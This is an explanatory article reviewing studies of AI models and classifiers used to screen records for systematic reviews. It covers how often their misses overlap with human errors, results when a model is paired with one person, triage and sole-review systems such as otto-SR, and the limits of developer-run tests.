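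Sanghera and colleagues provide more direct evidence from 119,695 records in the 23 Cochrane reviews. GPT-4o found 90.4% of eligible studies and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found 82.3%. Together, under the "either" rule, they found 93.7%, but they would have found 98.3% if their misses were independent. For pairs in which both models missed some studies, the results imply correlations between their misses of about 0.3 to 0.4. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may miss fewer studies, but Kim and colleagues' findings give little reason to expect their misses to overlap less.

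Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select the right answer. With enough resources, screening teams can instead keep every record that any model selects and read the full article.

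### Do people and AI make different mistakes?

Figalová and colleagues also compared models with people. The review's lead author screened every record, and four trained students split the same records among themselves. The table shows how many of the 316 eligible records each pair missed, and the correlations these counts imply.

| Pair | Both missed | Expected if independent | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
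| Lead author and students | 6 | 9.6 | −0.08 |
| Lead author and GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9.4 | −0.01 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 20 | 9.7 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 21 | 12.5 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4 run twice | 40 | 9.4 | 0.68 |

The lead author and GPT-5.4 together found 307 eligible records, compared with 310 for the lead author and the students, and both pairs kept almost exactly the same number for full-text screening. How often two reviewers agreed was a poor guide to how many eligible studies they found. The two GPT-5.4 runs agreed on 91.7% of records and together found the fewest eligible studies, while the lead author and the students agreed on 72.8% and found the most.

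The correlations in the table are probably too low. Figalová and colleagues established eligibility only for records that at least one of four screenings had kept, two by people and two by AI, so the counts leave out any study that all four missed. If there were ten such studies, the correlation between the lead author and GPT-5.4 would rise from about zero to 0.12. The lead author also made all the final decisions about eligibility, so a record that only she had kept may have been more likely to count as eligible. That would make her look unusually good at catching studies that the other screeners missed. The students' correlation of 0.22 with GPT-5.4 has the first problem but not the second.

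In a study of medical diagnosis, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) gave five models 2,133 written cases that physicians had also diagnosed. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong. Adding even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally improved the physicians' results slightly. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of errors that people and models make.

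The figures also show considerable overlap in the cases that physicians and models miss. Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of all cases, but in 62% to 70% of the cases that a given model had missed. That implies a correlation of about 0.3 between physician and model errors. Physicians and models that miss the same case may still give different wrong diagnoses, which helps when a system counts votes. Screening has no equivalent benefit, because wrongly excluding a study has the same result whatever the reason.

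Sanghera and colleagues found that models tended to have lower sensitivity on the same reviews where people did, but this relationship explained only about 20% of the variation. They suggest that unclear criteria or reporting may make some reviews harder for both. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found something similar in everyday reasoning problems, where changing a single word could make both people and models more or less accurate.

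Other mistakes are made mainly by people or mainly by AI models. Mäntylä and colleagues examined disagreements in six software engineering reviews. In one, two people overlooked a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team that both models caught. In the same review, both models rejected a paper whose abstract mentioned time pressure only vaguely, but the human reviewers kept it. In another review, both models confused using AI to test software with testing AI itself, even though the criteria distinguished the two. A person helped correct that mistake, which adding a second model would not have done.

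A reasonable working range for the correlation between a person's errors and an AI's is therefore 0 to 0.3. In the 5,000-record example, the pair would miss between 1.3 and 4.3 eligible studies before adjudication. Two people with the crowd trial's correlation of 0.06 would miss about 2.4, so replacing one of them with this AI could change the number of missed studies by anything from about one fewer to about two more.

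## How well does AI screen studies alongside one person?

Most tests of AI screening score the AI alone, by comparing its decisions with a human team's. They measure how many eligible studies the AI finds, but not how many it finds that a human partner missed, and catching those missed studies is the reason for having a second reviewer. In the few studies that have scored a person and an AI together, the benefit of adding the AI ranged from none to almost as much as a second person would have given.

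### Classifiers before language models

In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, Gartlehner, Wagner and colleagues (2019) found no benefit from pairing AI with one reviewer. Five teams of professional reviewers screened the same 2,472 abstracts on treatments for depression, looking for 42 trials that an earlier review had included. In each team, two people first screened 300 abstracts to train DistillerAI, a classifier built into commercial review software. One person then screened the remaining 2,172 without seeing DistillerAI's predictions, and a second person settled disagreements between the first person and DistillerAI.

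The single reviewers found 78% of the eligible trials, both alone and with DistillerAI added. Across the five teams, adding DistillerAI reduced misses from 32 to 31 out of 144, counting a trial once for each team that screened it. People had to settle 827 disagreements to find that one extra trial. DistillerAI alone found only 14% of the eligible trials, and for one team it found none of the 27.

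Two people would probably have done much better. On the training abstracts, which two people in each team screened independently, the pairs missed 5 of 66 eligible trials (8%). DistillerAI scored each abstract from 0 to 1 and kept those at 0.5 or above, about 2% of the total. Lowering the cut-off to 0.45 would have caught nearly every eligible trial, but it would also have kept about 65% of all the abstracts.

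A year later, a different classifier did far better. *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening* (Gates, Gates and colleagues, 2020) simulated replacing one screener in 11 completed systematic reviews from a Canadian research centre. A senior and a junior reviewer had both screened every record. Gates and colleagues trained Abstrackr, a free program, on the senior reviewer's decisions about the first 200 or 300 records, then used it in that reviewer's place for the rest. They kept any record that either Abstrackr or the junior reviewer selected.

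The median review lost none of its included studies, and the worst lost 3 of 21. Across the 11 reviews, the junior reviewers alone would have missed 45 of 570 included studies. With Abstrackr, they would have missed 8 to 10 (the article's figures for one review are inconsistent).

Abstrackr was more useful alongside a reviewer partly because it kept a median of 30% of the records it screened. In a review of people's experiences of urinary tract infections, it kept 864 records, while the two original reviewers had sent only 25 to full-text screening. Gates and colleagues therefore preferred having the senior reviewer reread Abstrackr's selections and discard those that looked ineligible. This approach missed 17 studies, but the team would have found 10 of them through the reference lists of the included studies.

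The simulation also favoured Abstrackr because the tool had learned from the senior reviewer's decisions. Any study that the junior reviewer had missed was on the final list only because the senior reviewer had kept it, and a study that both people had missed could not count against Abstrackr.

Review teams now use such classifiers as second reviewers in published work. One example is *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* (2026), a European Food Safety Authority report on new genetic techniques. The team trained DistillerSR's classifier on 4,472 references that people had screened twice for two earlier reports in the series. In validation tests, the classifier's sensitivity was above 92% and its specificity was about 94%. These conditions were close to the best case for a classifier, because the team was repeating an earlier search. Most reviews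 address a new question and have no such training data.

Other teams have relied on weaker checks. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a review for a Canadian guideline body, used DistillerAI as second reviewer for 2,574 records. The team cross-checked 20% of them, found no discrepancies and inferred that the tool had high sensitivity. But by then the software estimated that people had already found more than 95% of the eligible studies, so there were few left to miss. If three eligible records had remained among the 2,574, a random 20% sample would have missed all three about half the time.

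### Language models scored alone

Language models need no such training data, but their early results were erratic. Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, collected 19 studies, eight of which reported both kinds of screening error. The models wrongly excluded between 0% and 29% of eligible studies (median 10%) and wrongly kept between 1% and 83% of ineligible ones (median 28%). The abstract's label for the first range, "incorrect inclusion decisions", is easy to misread, but the tables show that these were eligible studies the models had excluded.

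Some of this variation comes from how strongly the instructions favoured inclusion. In one study of five reviews, changing from balanced to more inclusive instructions reduced the share of eligible records ChatGPT missed from 13% to 2%, but raised the share of ineligible records it kept from 48% to 83%. Screening that keeps so many ineligible records saves little work compared with reading every article in full.

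The models in these eight studies, from GPT-3 to early versions of GPT-4, are all now outdated. Clark and colleagues also judged most of the studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias, often because the researchers already knew the right answers or had adjusted the instructions to improve the results. The median of 10% is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would miss. Results also varied widely between reviews, even within one generation of models. GPT-4 found 84% of eligible records in one of the studies, while a GPT-4 tool in *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* found 99.2% across four other datasets.

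*Generative pretrained transformer models can function as highly reliable second screeners* (Vembye, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's models with the human screener they would replace. It estimates typical human performance from 22 reviews and tests the models on three psychology reviews. *How to Use Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) Models as Reliable Second Screeners* (Vembye, 2026) gives the study's figures. Student assistants found 78% of eligible studies, researchers in Vembye's own group 88%, and researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health 84%. Every model found more than 80% in all three test reviews, though GPT-4 could keep too many ineligible records when the criteria were complex.

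Vembye and colleagues recommend using a model as second screener only if it finds more than 75% of eligible studies, which is slightly below the average student assistant's performance. How safe that minimum is depends on whether the model and the person miss the same studies. A person who finds 87% and a model that finds 75% would together miss about 3% if their errors were independent, but about 8% if the correlation between their errors were 0.3. They scored the models alone, so their results cannot show which figure is closer.

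Other users of AIscreenR, Vembye and colleagues' software for this kind of screening, got a much lower result. *AIScreenR in herpes zoster HTA* describes a 2026 test on 11,445 records from an assessment of shingles vaccines. GPT-4o-mini kept 75 (61%) of the 123 records that the human team had sent to full-text screening. The evaluation concluded that the software should help put records in order for people to read, not replace a reviewer. GPT-4o-mini is an old, cheap model, but *Using OpenAI's GPT API models for Title and Abstract Screening* (Vembye, 2026) recommends trying it first because in many cases it performs as well as GPT-4 and GPT-5 models.

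The setup probably explains part of the low score. About 14% of the records had no abstract, and AIscreenR tends to exclude records that contain too little information. The model was also instructed to include a study only if it met every criterion, with no separate rule for doubtful cases. Some of the 48 records it missed were probably ineligible, since people send doubtful records to full-text screening and reject many of them there. A team that first tried the model on a sample and applied the 75% rule would probably have rejected the model or rewritten the instructions.

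### Language models paired with a person

The table separates results for AI alone from results for a person and an AI together. In the combined results, a record stays in if either keeps it, except in the DistillerAI study, where a second person settled disagreements.

| Study and AI | AI alone found | One person found | Together found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues, DistillerAI | 14% | 78% | 78% |
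| Gates and colleagues, Abstrackr | 85% | 92% | 98% to 99% |
| Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with lead author | 83% | 83% | 97% |
| Figalová and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with students | 83% | 82% | 94% |
| Clark and colleagues, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Median 90% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Vembye and colleagues, OpenAI models | Above 80% | 78% to 88%, in other reviews | Not scored |
| *AIScreenR in herpes zoster HTA*, GPT-4o-mini | 61% | Not scored | Not scored |

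Of the three studies that scored pairs, the scoping review of the social meaning of gaze used the most recent models. GPT-5.4 found about as many eligible records as the human screeners. It kept 493 of the 1,131 records, compared with 477 for the lead author and 509 for the students, so it also created about as much extra reading. Gemini 3.1 found slightly more of the eligible records (84%) than GPT-5.4 or any of the people, but it kept 641 records.

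How many eligible records a team loses by using GPT-5.4 depends on whom the model replaces. Replacing the students lost three of the 310 eligible records that the two human workflows had found together, while replacing the lead author lost 14. The lead author knew the subject best and had already read the titles of all 5,291 records from the search, though her role in the final eligibility decisions probably exaggerates the difference. Still, a team that uses the model to save its most expensive person's time may lose its better screener.

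Pairing the lead author with Gemini 3.1 matched the two human workflows' 310 but left 115 more articles to read in full.

The number of records in each file also seemed to affect how many eligible ones the models found. GPT-5.4 found 83% of them when it received the records in files of about 100, but 67% when it received all 1,131 in a single file with the same criteria. Gemini 3 dropped from 77% to 66%. Figalová and colleagues did not design the study to isolate the effect of file size, but a drop of 16 percentage points is larger than the differences between most of the models they tested. A team that uses the same model with a different procedure therefore cannot assume it will match the published accuracy.

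Repeating the same procedure changed which studies the model selected. Two GPT-5.4 runs a day apart found 261 and 262 eligible records, but 14 appeared only in the first run and 15 only in the second. A team that ran the model once would not have seen this difference. The second run added 15 eligible records to the first run's total, while the lead author's decisions added 46.

Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which Figalová and colleagues ran in March 2026. Better models may follow the criteria more closely, but they will still have to work from the same abstracts, and in this review neither the lead author nor the students found more than 83% of the eligible records either.

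There is much less evidence on full-text screening, the stage where Cochrane requires a second person. Clark and colleagues found one study that tested this stage separately. GPT-4 made the wrong decision on 46% of peer-reviewed articles in English, 22% of reports published outside journals and 4% of articles in other languages, but each group had only 50 documents. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tested the much newer GPT-5 on full texts in three orthopaedic reviews, but as an addition to two people. Vembye notes that there is also a legal obstacle, because many countries' agreements with publishers do not allow reviewers to upload full articles to commercial AI services.

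### Checking only the exclusions

A team can also have one person screen every record and the AI check only those the person excluded. The records the person kept go on to full-text screening, where reviewers can remove any that are ineligible. Human teams already use a version of this, with a second person in place of the AI. *An evaluation of DistillerSR’s machine learning-based prioritization tool for title/abstract screening* describes this "liberal accelerated" method, in which one reviewer can keep a record but two must agree to exclude it.

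In *Agreement Between Heart Rate Variability*, a review of ways to estimate exercise thresholds, one author screened the titles and abstracts and then ran a DistillerSR feature called "Check for Screening Errors". The feature divides the screened records into ten parts, trains a classifier on nine of them and predicts the decisions in the tenth, repeating this until it has covered every record. It then flags excluded records that resemble the included ones. This can catch a slip, such as pressing the wrong key. It is much less likely to catch a criterion that the reviewer misread from the start, because the classifier learns the same misreading from the reviewer's decisions. A language model that works from the written criteria avoids this problem, provided the criteria match what the team meant.

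Mäntylä and colleagues provide the best evidence that language models can expose human errors. They examined 108 disagreements between people and models in six software engineering reviews. In four cases, the reviewers read the model's reason and accepted that they had overlooked a relevant paper. One was the study of time pressure that two people had missed. Another was a paper on women in open-source software, which the reviewers had excluded because its abstract said little about participation. It was unclear whether a fifth case was also a human error.

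The counts also suggest roughly how well a model would work as a checker. Among more than 1,000 papers, the models flagged about 62 that people had excluded, and four of those flags were right, or about one in 16. One of the false alarms was a diabetes study that a model had kept because its abstract mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. Rechecking so few papers would not have taken long. A higher share of flags might be right for someone screening alone, since in four of the six reviews at least two people had already agreed on the decisions the models were checking.

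In 45 other cases, at least one model rejected a paper that people had kept. One model excluded a study done at Volvo Trucks on the grounds that the company was not part of the software industry. Such mistakes do no harm when the AI checks only the papers that people excluded. If the AI is an independent second reviewer and disagreements go to adjudication, somebody has to read each of these papers again and might wrongly accept the model's decision. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend using models to double-check human decisions, particularly for inexperienced reviewers and small teams.

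These models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were cheap and are now dated. Some of their errors also came from the instructions. In one review, a paper had to meet only one of two criteria, but the models wrongly excluded four papers for not meeting both. Mäntylä and colleagues advise asking the model about each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary software. Vembye and colleagues independently recommend a separate instruction for each criterion in complex reviews.

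A larger test of the checker design is planned. *Detecting false exclusions in single-reviewer literature screening by using AI tools* (Affengruber, Kleijnen and Gartlehner, 2026), a protocol published in January, describes a comparison of four screening programs: ASReview, DistillerSR's AI system, EPPI-Reviewer and Rayyan. The study will apply each program to single reviewers' decisions from two published reviews and count how many false exclusions it detects. Two reviews are too few to show how much that number varies between topics. The results do not appear to have been published yet.

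### When the AI finds what people missed

If a test uses the human team's list of included studies as the correct answer, the team scores 100% by definition, and any eligible study that only the AI found counts as a false inclusion. This is why human reviewers have an error rate of zero in Clark and colleagues' tables. Such a test can show that an AI does worse than a human pair, but not that it does better.

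The same standard can also make the AI look more sensitive than it is, because the test doesn't record a miss when the AI and the team overlook the same study. An AI whose mistakes differ from the team's would be a more useful partner, but the test doesn't count the relevant studies it finds that the team missed.

A test's result also depends on which stage of the review supplies the correct answers. If the test uses people's decisions about abstracts, as the shingles evaluation did, an AI that correctly rejects an ineligible record can be counted as having missed an eligible one. Using the final list of included studies avoids this, but that list depends on full-text decisions, which researchers rarely check for errors, according to *Updated Approach to Error Rates in Systematic Review Screening*.

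The studies that scored pairs took their correct answers from different sources. In the DistillerAI study, Gartlehner and colleagues used the final list of an earlier review, of which Gartlehner was also the first author, rather than the five teams' own decisions, so they could measure the 8% of trials that pairs of people missed. Gates and colleagues accepted the original reviewers' final decisions. In their planned study, Affengruber and colleagues will also use the decisions of two reviewers as the standard, so a program will get no credit for finding something that both reviewers missed.

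Mäntylä and colleagues let the reviewers change their minds after reading the models' explanations. This credits a model for what it finds, but it leaves the reviewers to judge their own mistakes. They may defend a bad decision or accept a persuasive but wrong explanation.

Figalová and colleagues sought the full text of every record kept by at least one of four workflows (two human, two AI), so a study that only an AI had kept could still be counted as eligible. The lead author judged the full texts without seeing the earlier decisions, though she had screened the same abstracts herself. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 records that all four workflows had rejected. Eleven were clearly irrelevant, but the other two should have gone to full-text screening, and nobody has established whether they were eligible. Reading a random sample of the remaining rejected records in full would have given an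 estimate of how many eligible studies all the workflows had missed.

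## Can AI discard or select studies that no person reads?

In triage and sole review, nobody reads the records the AI discards, so the review team can recover an eligible study it rejects only through a reference list or some other extra search. The AI may therefore need much higher sensitivity than it would if a person also read every record.

### Ranking the records

No records are lost if people read the whole ranked list, but a team that stops partway down discards every record below that point.

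Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested whether a team could safely stop screening early. They repeated the database searches of 25 recent Cochrane reviews and asked GPT-5 to rank the resulting 144,120 abstracts by likelihood of inclusion. For each review, GPT-5 received the criteria and the abstract of one included trial. They decided beforehand to call a tool highly useful if it placed every included study in the first 500 abstracts or the top 15%.

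GPT-5 fell well short, ranking only 425 of the 535 main study reports in the top 15% of abstracts. A team that stopped there would have missed the other 110 (21%), and finding them all would have meant reading 89% of the abstracts. GPT-5 ranked supplementary publications, such as protocols and subgroup analyses, even less well. Finding those too would have meant reading 96%, although missing a protocol does little harm if the team already has the main report. Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to read every abstract.

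Sung and colleagues' results for ASReview, the program that learns from a reviewer's decisions, are less damaging. They tested it on ten of the reviews and stopped after 500 abstracts in each. By then they had read at most about 6% of the 80,298 abstracts the ten searches returned, and ASReview had presented 373 of the 419 included publications (89%). They acknowledge that the other 46 might have appeared soon afterwards. Stopping at 500 abstracts is therefore too early in searches averaging 8,000, but the test didn't continue long enough to find a safe stopping point.

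GPT-5's full ranking is known, and the studies it ranked low are a problem that Sung and colleagues could not explain. Part of the reason may be that ranking thousands of abstracts against one another is harder than comparing each one with a list of criteria.

### Discarding only what two models reject

The same model looks much safer in *Dual-Model LLM Ensemble via Web Chat Interfaces Reaches Near-Perfect Sensitivity*, which paired GPT-5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models screened 736 titles and abstracts from 16 Cochrane reviews and excluded a record only if both rejected it. Together they kept 329 of the 330 eligible studies (99.7%, 95% confidence interval 98.3% to 100%). They lost three in a second test, which sent them the records through software instead of a chat window. Gemini alone kept 94.5% to 98.2% in single runs.

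The trade-off was a specificity of 49.3%, so the pair also kept about half of the ineligible records. This largely reconciles the two studies, because a model can be safe at a cut-off that discards fewer records and unsafe at one that discards more. Sung and colleagues wanted to discard 85% of all abstracts, whereas the two-model rule discarded only about half of the ineligible ones.

The samples also differed in their share of eligible studies, which was 45% of the 736 records but 0.8% of the abstracts in Sung and colleagues' searches. Using such a rich sample is reasonable, because an ordinary search would have to return about 42,000 records to supply 330 eligible studies. But it greatly inflates the share of kept records that are eligible. That share was about 61% for the two models. With the same sensitivity and specificity in Sung and colleagues' searches, they would keep about 73,600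 abstracts, of which about 1.5% would be eligible.

Sanghera and colleagues measured this effect. On a balanced sample of 800 records, up to 92.7% of the records that a model kept were eligible. On the full search results, between 0.4% and 9.6% of the records kept by the best combinations of model and instructions were eligible. Their sensitivity did not fall in the same way, but it varied from 75.6% to 100%.

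A sample rich in eligible records could still inflate sensitivity indirectly. The 16 reviews supplied only 46 records each on average, and GPT-5.4 found fewer eligible records in Figalová and colleagues' review when it received a much longer file. Specificity could be higher or lower in an ordinary search. If the 406 ineligible records were mostly close to eligible, the models would probably reject more than half of the records in such a search, many of which are on unrelated subjects.

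If the two-model figures did hold, triage would lose fewer eligible studies than in the earlier example of 5,000 records and 100 eligible studies, where an AI with 90% sensitivity followed by one person lost 21.7. The two models would leave that person about 2,580 abstracts to read, and the review would lose 13.3 eligible studies, or 14.5 at the bottom of the confidence interval. If the person read all 5,000 abstracts, the review would lose 13. Adding more models, and discarding a record only if all of them reject it, could reduce the AI's share of the loss further. However, each added model would leave more ineligible records for the person to read, and models tend to miss some of the same studies.

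Tests on more ordinary mixtures of records give less consistent results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* reports tests of three models on five reviews, each with between 20 and 70 eligible studies. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced the reading by 62% to 97% and kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies, where 90% would mean losing two from a review with 20. Qwen 2.5 kept only 77% to 89%.

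Triage is probably safest when a team is updating a review, because it can refine its instructions to the AI on records that people have already screened. A team with a new question has no earlier round to test against. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports that this approach kept every study finally included in one living review (a review that is continually updated) and would cut the work of screening updates by about 80%.

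### The first tests of AI as sole reviewer

In *Prompting is all you need*, Cao, Sang and colleagues (2024) compared an AI with two people working through the whole screening process. They assembled ten reviews with more than 170,000 records and instructed GPT-4 to reason through each eligibility criterion in turn. GPT-4 judged full articles without a separate round of abstract screening. It kept an average of 97.5% of eligible studies, and 89.7% in the worst review.

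For comparison with the AI, four researchers experienced in systematic reviews completed a calibration exercise and then screened five of the reviews in pairs. The pairs kept 90.9% of eligible studies at the abstract stage but only 75.1% after full-text screening, and in one review only 44.1%. The AI had higher sensitivity in all five reviews, and the difference was statistically significant in four.

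The comparison favoured the AI in two ways. People had two chances to wrongly exclude each study, while the AI had one. The original authors' decisions also served as the correct answers, so the recruits were marked wrong whenever they read a criterion differently from those authors. Two experienced screeners missed more than half of the eligible studies, and a different reading of the criteria seems a more likely reason than carelessness. However, the AI worked from the same written criteria and usually came closer to the original authors' decisions.

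Cao and colleagues (2024) estimated that screening 7,000 articles for a review would take two people 530 hours and cost $10,000, while the AI would take one day and cost $430. Across their datasets, screening would have cost between $1,386 and $67,872 with two people at $20 an hour, and between $196 and $12,661 with the AI. Sending the articles in batches would have halved the AI's cost.

A team that skips abstract screening needs the full text of every record its search returns. The test mainly used articles that were free to read, which in the largest dataset meant 3,659 of 130,436. Cao and colleagues suggest that reviewers could start extracting data from whatever the AI includes and remove ineligible articles as they go. Reviewers would then catch articles the AI wrongly included, but nobody would check the ones it excluded.

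A commercial platform called Loon Lens had similarly good results on abstracts a few months later. In *Loon Lens 1.0 Validation*, Janoudi, Uzun and colleagues repeated eight reviews that Canada's Drug Agency had done to inform decisions on paying for medicines. Loon Lens screened 3,796 records and missed 3 of the 287 that people had kept. It also kept 167 that people had excluded, so the team would have had 451 articles to read instead of 287, or 57% more. Janoudi and colleagues describe the additional full-text screening as 37%, but that is the share of the 451 that were ineligible.

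Most of these reviews concerned a single named drug, which makes eligibility easier to judge than in many reviews. The platform's developers ran the test and screened the records themselves to produce the correct answers. They screened before running Loon Lens, so they could not fit their decisions to its output, but an AI and its developers might still apply the criteria the same way, and outsiders might dispute that interpretation.

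### otto-SR

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim for using AI as the sole reviewer. It describes otto-SR, a system that screens articles, extracts data and judges risk of bias. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

otto-SR and pairs of human researchers screened 32,357 records from five reviews. otto-SR kept 96.7% of eligible studies and the human pairs kept 81.7%, with specificities of 97.9% and 98.1%. In the extraction test, which covered 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and humans were right 79.7% of the time. otto-SR's judgments of risk of bias agreed closely with the correct answers for randomized trials (0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely for studies of diagnostic tests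 (0.74). The study did not compare these judgments with human ones.

| AI | Eligible studies the AI kept | Eligible studies human pairs kept | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.7% | Not scored | Cochrane authors' final decisions |
| GPT-4, Cao and colleagues (2024) | 97.5% in ten reviews | 75.1% in five of them | Original authors' decisions |
| Loon Lens | 99.0% | Not scored | Its developers' abstract screening |
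| otto-SR | 96.7% | 81.7% | Original authors' final decisions |

The human figure of 81.7% is the weak point of the comparison because, as with the crowd trial's volunteers, a team working on its own question would probably do better. The people tested were graduate-level researchers screening for reviews that others had designed, and they and the AI were again scored on how closely they matched the original teams' decisions after full-text screening. Elicit, which sells a competing tool, puts the sensitivity of human pairs in full-text screening at 98%. That figure and otto-SR's are not directly comparable, but the difference of 16 percentage points shows how much a claim to be "better than two people" depends on which people are tested.

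The extraction test had a more reliable answer key because blinded adjudicators checked the original reviews' data before scoring anyone, so the key did not just repeat the original authors' mistakes. The people still got about one value in five wrong, in line with the high error rates found in other studies of extraction.

Another problem is that the screening tests of both otto-SR and the 2024 system used published reviews, which list their included studies. A model whose training data contained those lists might recognize an eligible study without applying the criteria. Cao and colleagues (2024) kept their datasets offline to reduce this risk, but the reviews themselves were still online.

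### What happened in the Cochrane reviews

In one part of the otto-SR study, the system reproduced and updated a whole issue of the Cochrane Library, with 12 reviews and 146,276 records. According to Cao's abstract for a health economics conference in May 2026, this took two days and would take people about 12 years. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with the 64 the original authors had found. In the new meta-analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in another.

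If Cochrane's two-person teams had simply missed the other 50 studies, they would have found only 56% of the eligible ones. No other evidence on human pairs shows a rate nearly that low. Because otto-SR was also updating the reviews, some of the 50 may be newer than the original searches. Others may have been included under a broader reading of the criteria. The first abstract, from June 2025, gives a median of two probably missed studies per review, so half of the reviews must account for most of the additional studies.

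otto-SR's own misses were few. The median review lost no eligible studies, and the spread (an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25) implies that about three of the 12 lost at least one.

People were also more involved than the early publicity suggested. In their first abstract, Cao and colleagues concluded that language models could conduct and update reviews "autonomously" with "superhuman performance". In a revised abstract, they dropped both expressions and explained that two people had reviewed every discrepancy and that the meta-analyses used data that people had verified. The May 2026 conference abstract still included the word "superhuman".

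This human check depended on the original reviews, because two people knew to look wherever otto-SR and the Cochrane reviews differed. A new review has no earlier list of studies to compare with, so nobody would know which of the AI's decisions to question. The Cochrane results are therefore good evidence for using AI to find errors in existing reviews, which is closer to the checker design, but weaker evidence for using it as the sole reviewer.

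Independent testing would settle much of this, but as of 2026 the developers of otto-SR had not released it publicly. The librarian who compiled the UBC page wrote in July 2025 that it could not be assessed without access, though the developers had offered a trial version once one was ready. The study has so far appeared as a preprint and a conference abstract.

### Developers testing their own tools

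The people who built these systems have also done most of the testing. Cao led both the 2024 study and the work on otto-SR, which is now being developed as a product. SeroTracker, a project that gathers surveys of antibodies to infections, lists both papers as its team's work. SeroTracker's own review was one of the ten in the 2024 test, and Cao and colleagues refined their instructions on its records, although the instructions also did well on the other nine. Developers have a strong incentive to report favourable results, and they choose which reviews to use and which humans to compare the AI with.

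Cochrane has become strict about such interests. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’* reports that a Cochrane journal invited the developer of an AI review tool to describe the system, published the article in October 2025 and retracted it a few months later over conflicts of interest. The article had disclosed that its authors held equity in the company. Cochrane is now running its own comparison, called CESAR, which includes fully automated screening and extraction. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* lists otto-SR and Loon Lens among the tools Cochrane assessed for CESAR, but two others ranked highest.

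### Would a person make a good AI worse?

If otto-SR's figures are right, an AI can beat a pair of human reviewers. It might then do better without human help, because a person who disagrees with it will more often be wrong. Whether it does better alone depends on what the person is allowed to do.

In the 5,000-record example, an AI with otto-SR's sensitivity would miss 3.3 of the 100 eligible studies. Adding a person who finds 87% of them, and keeping any record that either reviewer selects, would reduce the loss to 0.4 if their errors are independent, or 2.2 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Keeping only the records that both select would raise the loss to about 16.

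Adjudication falls between these extremes. If their errors were independent, the AI and the person would disagree about roughly 15 eligible studies, and the AI would be right about most of them. The team would do worse than the AI alone if the adjudicator wrongly rejected more than about one in five of these studies. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, that limit would drop to about one in 11, which a tired or overconfident adjudicator could easily exceed. The argument for letting the AI review alone is therefore sound when the alternative is giving a human a veto, and plausible when the alternative is ordinary adjudication.

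A person who rereads only the records the AI excluded can recover eligible studies and cannot remove any, but the work would be very inefficient. The AI would discard about 4,800 records, including three eligible studies. If the person's errors were independent of the AI's, the person would find one eligible study for every 1,700 abstracts read, or one for every 4,500 if the correlation were 0.3. A team with that much time might find more studies by searching another database.

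All of this assumes that the AI's true sensitivity in the review at hand is 96.7%. A team using AI as the sole reviewer cannot tell from the screening itself whether it is.

### Failures that nobody sees

An average sensitivity can hide a review in which the AI fails badly. In Cao and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4 with a basic instruction to include or exclude kept an average of 65.6% of eligible full texts, but only 11.8% in one review. Better instructions raised the average to 97.5%. The researchers could measure this because they already knew which studies were eligible. A team without that information would have received a list of included studies with either set of instructions, and couldn't have told from the list how many eligible studies were missing.

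A change of model can have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues gave the same abstract-screening instructions to three successive versions of GPT-4. The January 2024 version kept 94.5% of eligible records and the April version kept 83.5%. GPT-4o, released in May, kept 79.5%, so it missed nearly four times as many as the January version. The three performed almost equally on full texts. These models are long out of date, but companies still replace models often, and a team might not expect a newer one to miss so many more abstracts.

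*PARIS* (2026), which describes a system of several AI agents for producing whole reviews, cites a test of 18 models on three reviews. The models cut one reviewer's workload by 33% to 93%, depending strongly on how the criteria were worded.

Losing three studies at random would rarely change a review's conclusion. Misreading a criterion is more dangerous because it removes studies of one kind, such as every trial with an unusual comparison group, and those trials may have different results from the others. When an AI works alone, there is no second reader who might disagree and expose the mistake.

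Most of the available tools belong to private companies that do not disclose how they work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief argues in Nature's *Why AI can’t be trusted to write scientific reviews* (2026) that nobody can therefore examine whether a tool favours trials with good results for a particular drug company. This is slightly overstated, because outsiders could give a tool a set of trials with known results and see which ones it excluded, without seeing its code. They would need access to the tool, though, and would have to test each new version.

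The editor also argues that people must verify AI output because models can invent information. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, says of these tools in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, "We don't have the evidence base for a blanket roll-out." Even with more recent models, a paper covered in Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (3 December 2026) still calls for human oversight.

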